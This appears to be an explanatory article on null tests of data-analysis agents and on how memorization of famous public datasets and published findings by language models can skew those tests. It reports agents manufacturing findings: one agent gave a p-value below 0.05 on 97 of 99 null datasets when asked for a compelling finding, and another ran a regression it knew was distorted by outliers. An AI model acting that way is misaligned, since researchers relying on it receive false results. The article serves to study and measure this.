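# Memorized public datasets in null tests of data-analysis agents

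## What a null dataset tests, and why the choice of dataset matters

A null probe tests data-analysis software by giving it a dataset that contains no effect, asking whether there is one, and recording the answer. Testers often make this dataset by altering a well-known public one until the effect is gone. The altered dataset is a true null, but the language model that the software uses may have been trained on the original, because training text can include public tables and the papers about them. The software's answer may then come partly from what the model memorized.

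A data-analysis agent is a language model that can read files, write code, run it and act on the output. In a typical task, described by Miao, Mu and colleagues (2026) in *Fisher-R1*, the agent receives a scientific question, a dataset and a description of the columns, but is not told which statistical method to use. It inspects the data, tries out code and returns a method, a p-value (explained below) and a verdict on whether the data support an effect. Researchers already use such agents. Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026), in *Inference After Coding Agents*, cite a survey from February and March 2026 in which 20% of quantitative social scientists, and 39% of the economists among them, regularly used coding agents.

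Null tests address the worry that agents make false findings easy to produce. *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments* (2026) argues that agents can produce many plausible, statistically supported associations, while scientific publishing rewards positive results and neglects null ones. Every effect an agent reports from null data is false, so researchers can easily count the false findings. They can't do this directly in ordinary research, where they don't know which effects are real.

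### Making a null dataset

Real datasets have advantages over ones invented from scratch. Their columns are correlated in untidy, realistic ways, they come with a research question, and they require no new data collection. Gunsilius and colleagues ran their tests on both real and simulated data because the stylized look of simulated data might itself change how an agent chooses its analysis. One convenient source of real data is BLADE, a benchmark that pairs public datasets with questions from published research, such as whether referees give more red cards to soccer players with dark skin. In *Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science*, Rewolinski, Zane and colleagues (2026) ran null probes on eleven BLADE datasets.

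Nulling a dataset means altering it to remove the relationship being tested. There are three common ways to do this, which we can illustrate with six imaginary workers and the question of whether a training course raises wages.

| Worker | Age | Years in work | Took course | Hourly wage | Wage, shuffled | Wage, drawn at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22 | 2 | no | 11 | 20 | 17.3 |
| 2 | 27 | 6 | yes | 16 | 11 | 14.8 |
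| 3 | 34 | 13 | no | 13 | 15 | 12.1 |
| 4 | 41 | 20 | yes | 20 | 21 | 19.6 |
| 5 | 48 | 27 | no | 15 | 13 | 16.9 |
| 6 | 55 | 34 | yes | 21 | 16 | 11.4 |

In the original data the workers who took the course earn 19 an hour on average and the others earn 13.

Shuffling the outcome column randomly reassigns the same six wages among the workers. This breaks the relationship between wages and the other columns (course, age and experience). In this shuffle both groups happen to average exactly 16, but most shuffles leave some accidental difference. The relationships among the other columns don't change, so older workers still have more experience. Each column also keeps its marginal distribution, which is how often each value occurs in it.

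Replacing the outcome with random draws destroys the same relationships as shuffling it. The last column of the table shows such draws, taken from a bell curve with roughly the mean and spread of the real wages. Unlike shuffling, this also changes the column's marginal distribution, because the wages themselves are new.

Shuffling every column independently goes further:

| Row | Age | Years in work | Took course | Hourly wage |
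|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41 | 13 | yes | 13 |
| 2 | 22 | 34 | no | 16 |
| 3 | 55 | 2 | no | 21 |
| 4 | 34 | 27 | yes | 15 |
| 5 | 27 | 20 | yes | 20 |
| 6 | 48 | 6 | no | 11 |

Here no column is related to any other, though each keeps its original values. This can produce impossible rows, such as the second, where a 22-year-old has worked for 34 years. Each of the three operations leaves different clues to what the builder did.

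Statisticians also null real datasets to check their methods. *Meta-Analysis of High-Dimensional Surrogate Markers* (2026), for instance, describes a check on data from influenza vaccination studies. The statisticians shuffled the main outcome across people within each study and left the other measurements unchanged, so any positive result had to be false.

A dataset is null only for a particular question. Gunsilius and colleagues took two randomized experiments from economics and shuffled the column recording who received the treatment. For a third study, they added a column for an imaginary treatment that nobody had received. Shuffling the six workers' course column would remove any effect of the course, but wages would still rise with age, and an agent would be right to say so. Whoever builds a null test therefore has to decide in advance which claims count as false.

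### What score a faultless analyst would get

Researchers usually use the p-value to decide whether data show an effect. It is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if no effect exists (the null hypothesis). Stark (2016), in a comment on the American Statistical Association's statement about p-values, explains that when the p-value is small, either the null hypothesis is wrong, or it is right and something unlikely happened. By convention, many researchers call a result significant when the p-value is 0.05 or less.

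There are 20 ways to choose which three of the six wages go to the workers who took the course. Only the original assignment, which gives them 16, 20 and 21, produces a difference of at least 6 in favour of the course. So the exact p-value for a test of whether the course raises wages is 1/20, or 0.05, which is just significant.

Now suppose that a tester shuffles the wage column again and again. One time in twenty, on average, the shuffle hands 16, 20 and 21 back to the workers who took the course. The test then gives 0.05 and rejects the null hypothesis, correctly by its own rules, although the tester knows that the agreement is an accident. This is how a correct test behaves in general. If no effect exists, a valid p-value satisfies

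$$\Pr(p \le \alpha) \le \alpha$$

for every threshold α, and for an exact test with α = 0.05 the left side is 5%.

The score of a null probe is the false-positive rate, the share of runs on null data in which the agent reports an effect. The benchmark is about 5% if the agent tests at the 5% level, so a single false positive proves nothing about the agent. The builder should draw a fresh shuffle for each run, because a hundred runs on one shuffle would all share the same chance pattern. Gunsilius and colleagues drew 34 fresh datasets for each of their three real studies.

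Agents can report false positives far more than 5% of the time. Gunsilius and colleagues simulated trials of an employment programme that had no effect on any outcome, and asked OpenAI's GPT-6-Luna for a "compelling, defensible finding". It reported a p-value below 0.05 on 97 of 99 datasets. The code that agents write need not be the cause. The same researchers took programs that agents had written for a version of the trial with a real effect, and ran them unchanged on new datasets with no effect. The programs rejected the null hypothesis 4.1 to 5.9% of the time.

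The two figures differ because of when the analysis is chosen. A program written beforehand gets one chance at the new data, whereas an agent can look at several results and then decide which to report. If it looks at six unrelated outcomes and reports the one with the smallest p-value, it will report a significant result on 1 − 0.95⁶, or about 26%, of null datasets. The simulated trial offered eighteen outcome measures and a free choice of subgroup and model. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) describes the human version of this practice, in which a researcher tries one reasonable analysis after another until one gives a significant result, then reports only that one.

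A manufactured finding is an effect that an agent reports on null data because of how it analysed or described the data. An agent can manufacture a finding by searching for effects or by choosing a bad test. Miao and colleagues give an example of a bad test from cancer data, where a few extreme points produced a strong association under linear regression but none under a rank-based test. GPT-5.4 noticed the extreme points and ran the regression anyway. Null probes are meant to measure the tendency to manufacture findings, which matters because it would carry over to data that no model has seen.

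A low false-positive rate is also not enough, because an agent that answered "no effect" to every question would have a false-positive rate of zero. Test builders therefore also run the agent on intact data. This doesn't protect against memorization, because an agent that remembered the published answer could give it for both the intact and the nulled table, and look competent on the intact one.

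### Rows, findings, recognition and suspicion

"The model has seen this dataset" can mean several different things, and the evidence for one is often weak evidence for another.

A model may have memorized a dataset verbatim, meaning that it can reproduce rows or values exactly as they appeared in its training text. In *Elephants Never Forget*, Bordt, Nori and colleagues (2024) count a table as memorized if the model can consistently generate it. They reason that measurements contain random variation, which a model cannot reproduce without having seen the numbers. Success therefore shows that the model has stored the rows, but a model that fails may still hold rows that the tester's prompts did not bring out. Contamination is a broader term for any prior exposure that makes a test on the dataset invalid, whether or not the model can reproduce any of the data.

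An agent can recall a published finding without having memorized any rows of the dataset. One BLADE question asks whether an instructor's beauty affects student ratings, and anyone who remembers the original paper's abstract can answer it without opening the data. The natural test for this kind of recall is closed-book: the tester asks the research question and withholds the dataset. A correct answer is still ambiguous, since common sense might have produced the same guess.

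A model recognizes a table when it identifies which public dataset the table is, or comes from, using the names, the values or the context. A person can recognize the Titanic passenger list from its column headings without being able to recite one passenger's fare. Conversely, a model could have memorized every row of a table and still fail to recognize it after someone renames the columns.

An agent can also suspect that it is being tested without remembering any dataset. The 22-year-old with 34 years of work experience is enough to suggest that someone has tampered with the file. Gunsilius and colleagues found in early trials that agents noticed when the codebook (the document describing the columns) did not match the reduced dataset, and spent part of the analysis trying to reconcile the two. The wording of the task can also reveal a test. *DISCERN* (Huang, Tapia-Pacheco and colleagues,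 2026), a benchmark that plants defects in real public data, removed that clue by using the same prompt for defective and clean versions of a task. An agent that recognizes a famous dataset and knows which relationship ought to be in it can also become suspicious when it notices that the relationship is missing.

### The argument against famous datasets

The case for distrusting a null probe on a famous public dataset has three premises and a conclusion:

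1. The model has stored the dataset or its published finding.
2. Enough clues survive the alteration for the model to connect the altered table with what it has stored.
3. That connection changes what the agent reports.
4. So the probe's score mismeasures the agent's tendency to manufacture findings.

Gunsilius and colleagues avoided canonical experiments and renamed every variable, in case a model had memorized some of the results. These precautions are not evidence that memorization does harm, and the argument that it does could fail at any step.

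The premise that the model has stored the dataset would be false if the dataset became public only after the model's training cutoff, the date when its developer stopped collecting training text, or if it was so obscure that the model retained little or nothing of it. A failed attempt to extract rows would not prove that the rows are missing, for the reason given above, and it would not show whether the model remembers the published finding. To refute the premise, one has to show that the model has stored neither the rows nor the finding.

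A model may be unable to use what it has memorized, even if it has memorized a great deal. Anonymization replaces column names, category labels and context with neutral codes while keeping the relationships in the data. If a model given the anonymized table and the research question cannot identify their source, the second premise is doubtful. However, a sufficiently specific research question may identify the study on its own.

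The third premise concerns whether recognizing a dataset changes what an agent reports. An agent might know which dataset it has and still report what its code returned. Comparing its reports on null data with and without the identifying clues would test this. If the rate of reported effects stays the same, the agent remembers the dataset but isn't using that memory. Recalling a published effect would raise the rate, while suspecting that someone has altered the data would make the agent more cautious and lower it. There is some reason to expect remembered findings to favour reporting an effect. *Dead Science Walking* (2026) defines a "null result gap" as the share of published hypotheses that the literature presents as successes, minus the share that are true or replicate. Where this gap is positive, the literature that models learn from overstates the share of hypotheses that are true or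 replicate.

The three premises don't establish the conclusion on their own, because a distortion can be real but too small to matter. If an agent reports false findings on most null datasets anyway, a few extra "yes" answers from memory will hardly change its score. The two opposing effects could also cancel out, but then the score would be right only by luck. If people will use the agent on famous datasets, it is fair to count every false report, whatever caused it. But that count doesn't help someone who wants to know how often the agent will invent an effect in a newly collected dataset, where it has nothing to remember.

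## What language models have stored of public tables

A language model learns by predicting the next piece of text in a huge collection of documents. That collection may include public datasets, since most circulate as CSV files, which are plain text with one row per line and commas between the values. Bordt and colleagues note from earlier research that models memorize text that appears repeatedly in their training data. Famous datasets appear repeatedly because textbooks, tutorials and code repositories all carry copies. The opening rows appear most often, because many notebooks (documents that mix code with its output) begin by printing the top of the table.

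Outsiders can rarely check directly whether a language model was trained on a particular public table, because few developers publish their training text. Tabula-8B is an exception. Its builders further trained Meta's Llama 3 8B model on about four million tables from the web and GitHub, and released the tables. Gorla and Puduppully (2026), in *The Illusion of Generalization in Tabular Language Models*, searched those tables for the test datasets on which Tabula-8B had done best. They found all 753 rows of a dataset on women's participation in the labour force, including the answers the model was supposed to predict. A search for exact copies could have missed them, because the column named "kids618" in the test file was named "k618" in the training table.

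Eight of the ten top-scoring datasets overlapped with the training tables. The researchers looked only at high scorers, so this result can't be used to estimate how common overlap is among public datasets. The overlap took different forms. For one dataset of exercise sessions, they found no matching rows, but the task was to name the weekday of a given date, and 844 records in unrelated tables paired one such date with its weekday.

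Finding a table in the training text doesn't prove that the model retained it. Gorla and Puduppully found some evidence of retention when they compared Tabula-8B with a sister model that had learned the answer format but had not trained on the four million tables. Tabula-8B scored 17.9 percentage points higher on twelve stock and financial datasets, the kind with the most copies online, while the two models were level on fourteen other datasets.

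### Four tests for memorized rows

When the training text is secret, a tester has to look for memorized data in the model's output. Bordt and colleagues devised four tests for this and distribute them as a free software package. Each test gives the model part of a dataset and counts how often the model reproduces a missing part exactly.

The table of six workers from the previous section can show what the prompts look like. Suppose someone had published its first four data columns (age, years in work, course and wage) as a CSV file.

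| Test | Text in the prompt | Correct continuation |
|---|---|---|
| Header | the column names, then `22,2,no,11` and `27,6,yes,16` and `34,1` | `3,no,13`, then the rows below it |
| Row completion | `34,13,no,13` and `41,20,yes,20` | `48,27,no,15` |
| Feature completion | Age = 48, Years in work = 27, Took course = no, Hourly wage = | 15 |
| First token | `34,13,no,13` and `41,20,yes,20` | `48` |

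The header test gives the model the top of the file, cut off partway through an early row. The model passes if it completes at least the next row without error. *Testing Language Models for Memorization of Tabular Data*, the package's description on the Python software index PyPI, shows a real example using Iris, a classic table of flower measurements. The prompt stops in the fifth flower's row, after `5,3.`, and Meta's Llama-2-70b correctly continues with `6,1.4,0.2,Iris-setosa` and the rows that follow.

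Row completion works the same way but at random positions in the file, so a model can't pass just because it has seen the opening rows many times. Feature completion hides one value in a random row and shows the rest. It needs a column whose values are nearly all different, such as people's names or measurements with many decimal places.

In the first token test, the model has to produce only the first token of the next row. A token is the unit in which a model reads and writes text, and for a number it may be the first few digits. This test is easier to pass by guessing. In the workers' file, for example, the ages rise from row to row, so anyone could guess that the next one will be somewhat above 41. Bordt and colleagues therefore compared the models with the best of several simple predictors, one of which always gives the most common first token.

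In these tests, chat models have to continue a table, but they tend to discuss it instead. The prompts therefore include worked examples from other datasets, which show the task without revealing anything about the dataset under test.

A correct answer is stronger evidence of memorization when the value is harder to guess. In the Diabetes dataset of medical records, one column holds a score for family history of the disease, and about 67% of its values are unique. GPT-4 supplied the missing score in 243 of 250 rows. Someone who guessed right half the time would get about 125, with a standard deviation of about 8. Skill at medicine or statistics can't explain 243 correct answers, so GPT-4 must have been trained on these values.

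The same number of correctly completed rows can be much weaker evidence of memorization in another dataset. Iris contains many nearly identical rows, so a model can get some of them right by luck. GPT models completed one or two rows of a credit dataset called FICO, but the file has many duplicate rows consisting entirely of −9, which a model can continue without having memorized anything. Bordt and colleagues therefore judged each result by hand instead of setting a fixed pass mark.

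### What GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 reproduced

Bordt and colleagues ran the tests in 2023 and 2024 on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which are now old models. Their datasets included six popular ones that were freely available online before 2021 and five novel ones that were not freely available online before 2022. The table gives results for all six popular datasets and two of the novel ones.

| Dataset | First rows | Random rows, GPT-3.5 | Random rows, GPT-4 | Single values, GPT-3.5 | Single values, GPT-4 |
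|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Titanic | yes | 194 of 250 | 222 of 250 | 238 of 250 | 236 of 250 |
| Iris | yes | 35 of 136 | 125 of 136 | not possible | not possible |
| Wine | yes | 16 of 164 | 84 of 164 | 77 of 178 | 131 of 178 |
| Diabetes | yes | 18 of 250 | 79 of 250 | 237 of 250 | 243 of 250 |
| Adult | yes | 0 of 250 | 0 of 250 | 0 of 250 | 0 of 250 |
| California Housing | yes | 0 of 250 | 0 of 250 | 0 of 250 | 1 of 250 |
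| FICO | no | 1 of 250 | 2 of 250 | 2 of 250 | 14 of 250 |
| Spaceship Titanic | no | 0 of 250 | 0 of 250 | 0 of 250 | 2 of 250 |

Both models reproduced the first rows of every popular dataset. They also reproduced random rows of Titanic, Iris, Wine and Diabetes. On the other three novel datasets, neither model got more than 2 of 25 answers right in the row and single-value tests.

Bordt and colleagues conclude that the models had essentially memorized all four of these datasets. That fits the results for Titanic and Iris well. GPT-4 could write out all of Iris after seeing the first few rows. The Diabetes results are mixed, since GPT-4 completed under a third of the rows but nearly all the family-history scores. This is probably because row completion requires the model to know which patient comes next in the file, while feature completion supplies the rest of the patient's record as a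 cue. Feature completion is closer to what an agent faces in a null probe, where it often sees rows that are intact except for one column the tester has changed.

The results were different for Adult, a table of US census records with people's incomes. Its sampling-weight column has about as high a share of unique values as the family-history column in Diabetes (66%), yet neither model filled in a single value correctly. The first token test also showed no clear sign of memorization. The rows of Adult are in random order, so a model without memory of the file can't do better than always guessing the most common first token, which is right 26% of the time. GPT-4 scored 27%.

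Size may explain part of this. Iris has 150 rows and Wine has 178, so a web page can print either in full. California Housing has 20,640, and most pages that show any of it probably show only the first few rows. Agents also usually begin an analysis by printing the first few rows, so they see the ones a model is most likely to have memorized.

Bordt and colleagues also found signs that models had memorized financial data. They gave the models twenty days of prices and asked for the next day's. GPT-4's average error on the NASDAQ index was 0.07% for 2020, which was within its training period, and 1.30% for 2022, which was not. Repeating the previous day's value would have given an error of 1.20% in 2022. Share prices crashed in spring 2020, so calm markets can't explain the low error that year.

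### Model size and repetition

Bordt and colleagues cite earlier research finding that larger models usually memorize more, and in their own tests GPT-4 did somewhat better than GPT-3.5. They also tested five open models, which anyone can download. Most of these could recite the first rows of the popular datasets, but they could usually recite random rows only from Iris. Even Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion parameters, gave clear evidence of having memorized random rows only for Iris.

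Silvestri, Veglianti and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models Know the Table*, reran the four tests on six open models and found less consistent results. On Iris, Qwen-32B completed 182 of 250 rows and Llama-8B completed 5. Size didn't predict the result even within one family, as Qwen-7B completed 109 rows and the larger Qwen-14B completed 1. On Adult, all six models completed 0 of 250 rows, and on Titanic none completed more than 12.

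Their figures contradict each other, though. Every model scored 0 of 250 on the first token test for Iris, but a model that writes out a whole row correctly has also written its first token correctly, so Qwen-32B should have scored well over 100. Something probably went wrong with the prompts or the scoring in that test, and it would be unwise to rely on the study's other zeros. The package's description also warns that its chat prompts suit GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and recommends testing other models in their base versions, before they are trained as chat assistants.

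There is clearer evidence that repetition leads to memorization. Capano and Böhler (2026), in *Probing Memorization of Tabular In-Context Learning*, studied a different type of model, built specifically for tables, and controlled which rows it trained on. When they trained it repeatedly on a fixed set of rows from a single task, they detected moderate signs of memorization in 8 of 10 tasks. These signs largely disappeared under realistic training conditions. This fits the pattern in language models, where the rows reproduced word for word are the most-copied rows of the most-copied datasets.

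### Tests on models from 2026

Nobody seems to have published the four tests for a flagship model of 2026, but there is a different kind of evidence for one of those models, Claude Opus 4.6. In *Why Large Language Models Fail at Tabular Prediction*, Garnelo and Czarnecki (2026) checked which standard datasets it had already memorized, so that they could exclude them from their experiments. For Iris, which has three species, they gave the model labelled flowers of two species and asked it to label flowers of the third. A method that learns only from the prompt can't give a label the prompt never contained, and all eight conventional methods scored zero. Opus 4.6 recovered the hidden labels almost perfectly for Iris and a breast cancer dataset, and to a large extent for datasets on wine and bank customers.

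The experiment makes it very likely that Opus 4.6 brought outside knowledge to these tables, but Garnelo and Czarnecki's description of it as direct evidence of memorization is a bit too strong if it means memorized rows. A model that recognized Iris and had learned roughly how long each species' petals are could label the third species without recalling any individual flower. The breast cancer data has only two labels, so a model given examples of one, followed by patients whose data looked quite different, might guess the other.

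The older tests may also be getting harder to run on new models. For *KMMMU* (2026), a benchmark of Korean exam questions, researchers gave recent models the first 35% of each question and asked for the rest. The paper reports that GPT-5-Mini and Gemini-3-Pro usually refused. The same problem could affect header tests on tables, and a tester who counted only correct rows would treat a refusal as a sign that the model had not memorized the table.

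### Why a failed test proves little

A model that fails a memorization test may still have stored the rows. Nobody knows the tests' power, which is the chance that they detect memorization when it exists, because calculating it would require knowing what the model has stored. A pass is strong evidence of memorization, but only for the part of the dataset that the model reproduced.

GPT-4's answers about the FICO dataset, which is available only after registration, depended on the prompt. In ordinary conversation, it responded that it didn't know the column names because it had never seen the data. When Bordt and colleagues showed it examples of the task from other datasets beforehand, it listed the names. The earlier answer was wrong, and a tester who stopped there would have underestimated what the model had stored. Listing column names is still weaker evidence of training on the dataset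 itself than reproducing rows, since a model could have learned the names from papers that discuss the dataset.

A model may also have been trained on a dataset without memorizing any of its rows. The earlier versions of GPT-4 had not been trained on Spaceship Titanic, an artificial dataset from 2022. A later version, with training text up to December 2023, had learned its column names and the kinds of values in them, but showed no sign of having memorized rows. Silvestri and colleagues used a multiple-choice test that doesn't require exact recall, and found signs of prior exposure to the Adult dataset in every model for which they published a verdict.

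It is also unknown whether current models can recite the datasets that null probes use. The four tests mostly used practice datasets for machine learning, such as Titanic and Iris, and none of them covered the BLADE datasets, such as the one on red cards in soccer. The labour-force data in Tabula-8B's training tables are closer to that kind of research data, but Gorla and Puduppully showed only that the rows were in the training text and that the model predicted the answers well.

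### Realistic rows that are not copies

Models can also store a dataset's overall statistics without storing its rows. Bordt and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 the name of the California Housing dataset and its column names, again with examples from other datasets but none from this one, and asked it to make up rows. The generated rows had plausible coordinates in California, and their columns correlated with one another much as the real ones do. Only 0.1% were copies of real rows. On average, a generated row shared 3.1 of its 10 values with the most similar real row.

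The generated rows depended on temperature, a setting that controls how random the model's word choices are. At low temperature, the rows clustered around the most typical values. Raising the temperature made them more varied and more like the real data, but at high settings some fell outside the data's range.

In an earlier version of their study, Bordt and colleagues reported that the rows GPT models made up matched the correlations in California Housing and Titanic well but those in FICO poorly, even though the models could reproduce FICO's column names and formatted the rows correctly.

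Far more of the rows GPT-4 made up for California Housing were copies, 10.4%. This seems inconsistent with its result on row completion, where it completed 0 of 250 random rows from the same file. The copies may come mainly from the file's well-known opening rows, which GPT-4 could recite. Or GPT-4 may also have memorized other rows that the row completion prompt failed to elicit.

For a null probe, a model's knowledge of the correlations in a dataset may matter more than its ability to reproduce exact rows. Shuffling the house prices in California Housing would remove their relationship with income and location, but GPT-3.5 could generate rows that show this relationship when given only the column names. An agent could therefore expect the removed relationship even if it had not memorized any house prices.

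## What language models have stored of published findings

A study's full dataset may be on only a few websites, but its conclusion fits in one sentence and appears in far more documents, including articles that cite the study. A model could therefore have memorized the conclusion without any of the dataset's rows. That may be enough to affect a null probe, which tests only whether an effect exists.

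### The published record behind the BLADE datasets

The publications that Rewolinski and colleagues cite for their eleven BLADE datasets show how much can be written about one result. In 2014, Kiju Jung and three co-authors published "Female hurricanes are deadlier than male hurricanes". The title states the finding, so it appears in every bibliography that lists the article. Later that year the same journal printed several replies, including one titled "Female hurricanes are not deadlier than male hurricanes". A model trained on this exchange could reproduce either the claim or its denial.

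Independent analysts also wrote 29 reports on the question about red cards in soccer, using the same data, and disagreed about the answer. Other researchers later reanalysed the whole project. The beauty question goes back to a 2005 article by Daniel Hamermesh and Amy Parker. Rewolinski and colleagues also cite textbooks, such as *Applied Econometrics with R* and *Statistical Rethinking*, and textbooks usually print an analysis with the data.

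On the intact datasets, OpenAI's GPT-5.2-Codex leaned towards "yes" for beauty and red cards and "no" for hurricanes. It might have reached these answers by recalling published findings or by analyzing the data competently, and runs on intact data can't show which.

### Asking the question without the data

A correct answer in a closed-book test can come from three sources.

- **Recall of the study.** The model has stored the result of this particular study.
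- **General knowledge.** The model has learned that attractive people tend to receive better evaluations, and applies this to instructors.
- **The wording of the question.** People seldom ask whether hurricanes with female names kill more people unless someone has claimed that they do. "Yes" is also a good bet in a benchmark, since, as Rewolinski and colleagues remark, benchmark datasets typically have a clear answer.

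The distinction matters because only recall of the study is specific to a famous dataset. An agent that expects attractive instructors to get better ratings will also bring that expectation to a new dataset on teaching. If the expectation leads it to report a false effect there, that is a real fault in the agent, and a null probe should count it.

One way to separate recall from the rest is to compare studies published before and after the model's training cutoff. Suppose a model recalls a share $r$ of the older studies and always answers those correctly, and that it gets the others right at a rate $g$ through general knowledge and guessing. Its closed-book accuracy $a$ on the older studies is then

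$$a = r + (1-r)\,g, \qquad\text{so}\qquad r = \frac{a-g}{1-g}.$$

The model can't recall the newer studies, so its accuracy on them is an estimate of $g$. If it answers 80% of the older questions correctly and 65% of the newer ones, $r$ is 0.15/0.35, or about 43%. This is far more than the 15-point gap because the model would have guessed many of the recalled answers correctly anyway. The calculation assumes that old and new questions are equally easy to guess. It also assumes that recalled answers are correct, which is doubtful when published findings conflict, as they do about hurricanes.

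Another way to test whether a model remembers a finding is to ask for details that it couldn't work out by reasoning. *Approximate Recall, Approximate Forecasts* (2026) does this for past events that people had bet on in prediction markets. The model must say whether it remembers the event and, if so, give details such as the final score, venue or date. If not, it must estimate the probabilities by reasoning alone. A tester could similarly ask for a study's sample size or journal, but would have to check the answers because a model can invent them. A model might also know a study's conclusion without remembering anything else about it.

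### Benchmark questions that models answered without the files

*DSGym* (Nie, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports closed-book tests on three existing benchmarks for data-analysis agents. The models got the questions without the accompanying data files, so they should have failed. Accuracy fell by 86.8% on DAEval, 44.4% on DiscoveryBench and 40.5% on QRData. If these are relative falls, as the wording suggests, the models kept about 13% of their accuracy on DAEval, 56% on DiscoveryBench and 60% on QRData.

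The form of the questions probably explains much of the difference. A typical DAEval task is to find the number of rows left after cleaning a file and the median age of the passengers in it, and both numbers are hard to guess. QRData includes multiple-choice questions, some of them about which of two named conditions causes the other. A model may be able to answer those from the names alone.

Nie and colleagues then gave five leading models the questions without the files. They labeled a question "shortcut-solvable" and removed it if at least three models answered it correctly. They describe two examples from QRData in detail.

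One question is whether a variable called "smoke" is numerical or categorical. The model immediately answered "categorical", on the grounds that such a variable usually records whether someone smokes. The file is about smoking, but the model didn't need to know anything about the file to answer.

One question asks which group had more migraine patients free of pain 24 hours after acupuncture. The model identified the question as a textbook example, searched the computer for the data and found none. It then typed four numbers into a program from memory: 10 of 43 patients in the treatment group were pain-free, and 2 of 46 in the control group. The program calculated rates of 23.26% and 4.35%, and the model answered "treatment group".

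Someone could have guessed "treatment group" without knowing of the trial, so that answer alone wouldn't be evidence of recall. The counts are much better evidence, but they also make it hard to separate remembering a finding from remembering the data. When a dataset has only two columns, each with two possible values, four counts record everything except the order of the rows. A standard test on these four gives a p-value of about 0.01. An agent could run a correct significance test on data it had never opened, and a tester who checked only that it had run some code would miss this.

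Guessing from a question's wording must account for some of the questions Nie and colleagues removed, though they give no worked example of it. If five models each picked at random among three options, at least three of them would be right 21% of the time. With two options, this would happen half the time. These figures are only rough because real models tend to make similar guesses. The filter suits its purpose of keeping questions that require the data, but the share of questions it removes can't be used to measure how many findings the models remember.

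Every model scored lower on QRData after filtering, by up to about 21% in relative terms, and the smaller open models lost the most. A likelier reason than memorization is that the small models had answered few of the harder questions correctly before filtering. Larger models usually memorize more, so memorization alone wouldn't explain why the small ones lost the most.

### Recalling the size of an effect

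Yes-or-no questions are easy to guess, so a stricter test asks for a number. Holtdirk, Marcolongo and colleagues (2026), in *Automated reproducibility assessments in the social and behavioral sciences*, used such a test to check whether memory could have helped an agent that reanalysed published studies. They measured each result by Cohen's d, which expresses the difference between two groups in units of the spread within them:

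$$d = \frac{\bar{x}_1 - \bar{x}_2}{s}$$

Here $\bar{x}_1$ and $\bar{x}_2$ are the two averages and $s$ is the standard deviation within the groups. For the six imaginary workers, the averages are 19 and 13 and the standard deviation is about 2.3, so $d$ is about 2.6. Real effects are usually much smaller. Holtdirk and colleagues call an effect negligible below 0.2, small from 0.2 to 0.5, medium from 0.5 to 0.8, and large at 0.8 or above.

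Researchers gave Claude Opus 4.7 the reference and claim for each of 180 papers, but no data. They asked whether it recognized the paper and what the finding, main test statistic and sample size were. They told it to write "unknown" rather than guess. They then checked whether the effect size it recalled was within 0.05 of the published one, or within 0.20 by a looser standard.

The model's responses identified 14 of the 180 papers as known, but none of the effect sizes it gave fell within either range. The test therefore gave no reason to exclude any paper from the main results. Those results cover a smaller sample of 76 studies, and the agent reached the original conclusion in 96% of the studies it could analyse, compared with 74% for human analysts. The agent had the full text of each paper, including the published result, so memorized findings would have added little. It was instructed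 to compute its own statistic and not to copy the paper's.

How surprising it is that no effect size matched depends on how often a guess would match by luck. Suppose published effects were spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the model guessed a value somewhere in the middle.

| Accepted range | Chance that a guess falls in it | Expected matches in 14 guesses | Chance of no match in 14 guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
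| within 0.05 | 10% | 1.4 | 23% |
| within 0.20 | 40% | 5.6 | 0.08% |

Finding no match within 0.05 is unremarkable, but finding none within 0.20 would be very strange if the model had given 14 sensible numbers, since blind guesses should have produced five or six matches. Even if the effects were spread evenly between 0 and 2, the chance of no match within 0.20 would be only about 4%. The model probably answered "unknown" for many of the 14 papers, as the prompt encouraged, but the published table doesn't show how many numbers it gave.

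A model can also get an effect size wrong when it remembers part of the result correctly. In a study with two equal groups and $n$ participants in total, d is roughly $2t/\sqrt{n}$, where $t$ is the t-test statistic. If a model correctly recalled a $t$ of 3 but gave the sample size as 400 instead of 100, the effect would be 0.3 instead of 0.6 and fall outside both ranges.

If a tester required the model to give a number for every paper, some guesses would match by luck because the range is narrow. If each guess had a 10% chance of matching, a model that had never seen any of the 180 papers would still appear to have memorized about 18 of them. Comparing the share of matches with the share for papers published after the model's training cutoff would make this test more informative.

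The test by Holtdirk and colleagues is good evidence that Opus 4.7 can't readily reproduce the statistics of ordinary social science papers, but much weaker evidence about whether it has stored their conclusions. The prompt contained the claim, which gives the direction of the effect, so a correct direction in the answer would not have been evidence of memorization. The model's answer that it didn't know 166 of the papers isn't conclusive either, because GPT-4 gave the same answer about the columns of the FICO dataset but listed them when the prompt changed.

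### Which studies a model can recall

A test of scholarly references gives some idea of how recall depends on a topic's prominence. *Predictable Confabulations* (2026) reports that the quality of recall follows an S-shaped curve, which can be written as

$$\text{recall} \approx \sigma\left(a \log N + b \log f + c\right).$$

$N$ is the number of model parameters, $f$ is how much of the training data deals with the topic, and $\sigma$ is a function that rises from 0 to 1. $a$, $b$ and $c$ are fitted to the results. At the low end of the curve, models invent references that follow a standard template. In the middle, recall improves steadily with the logarithm of $N$ or $f$, so a larger model can make up for a less common topic. At the high end, recall levels off.

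The curve accounted for about 60% of the variation in results from 16 models. It describes references and may not apply to findings, although the two often occur in the same sentence. If it does apply, the studies behind BLADE's best-known datasets would be among the easiest to recall, and larger models would also recall more obscure ones. The 180 papers in the effect-size test would then be a poor guide to BLADE, because few of them are likely to be as famous as BLADE's hurricane study.

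*Predictable Confabulations* treats invented references as a predictable result of storing unevenly distributed knowledge in a limited space. A tester who gets a fluent answer about an obscure study therefore can't assume the model has memorized any of it, since it may have invented the whole answer.

*EconCausal* (2025) reverses the effect-size test, giving models the content of a study and asking for the reference. The benchmark mainly asks models to predict whether one economic variable raises or lowers another in a given setting. To see whether correct answers came from memory, its builders took questions based on 68 papers from 1991 to 2025 and asked 19 models, without internet access, to name the source.

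The models were given a short description of the setting, cause and outcome in each paper, and succeeded only if they correctly gave the title, at least one author and the journal. Closed models, which the public can use but not download, did so for 22.7% of the papers on average, and open models for 0.6%. The closed models' rate is high for such a strict test, especially since the papers weren't selected for fame.

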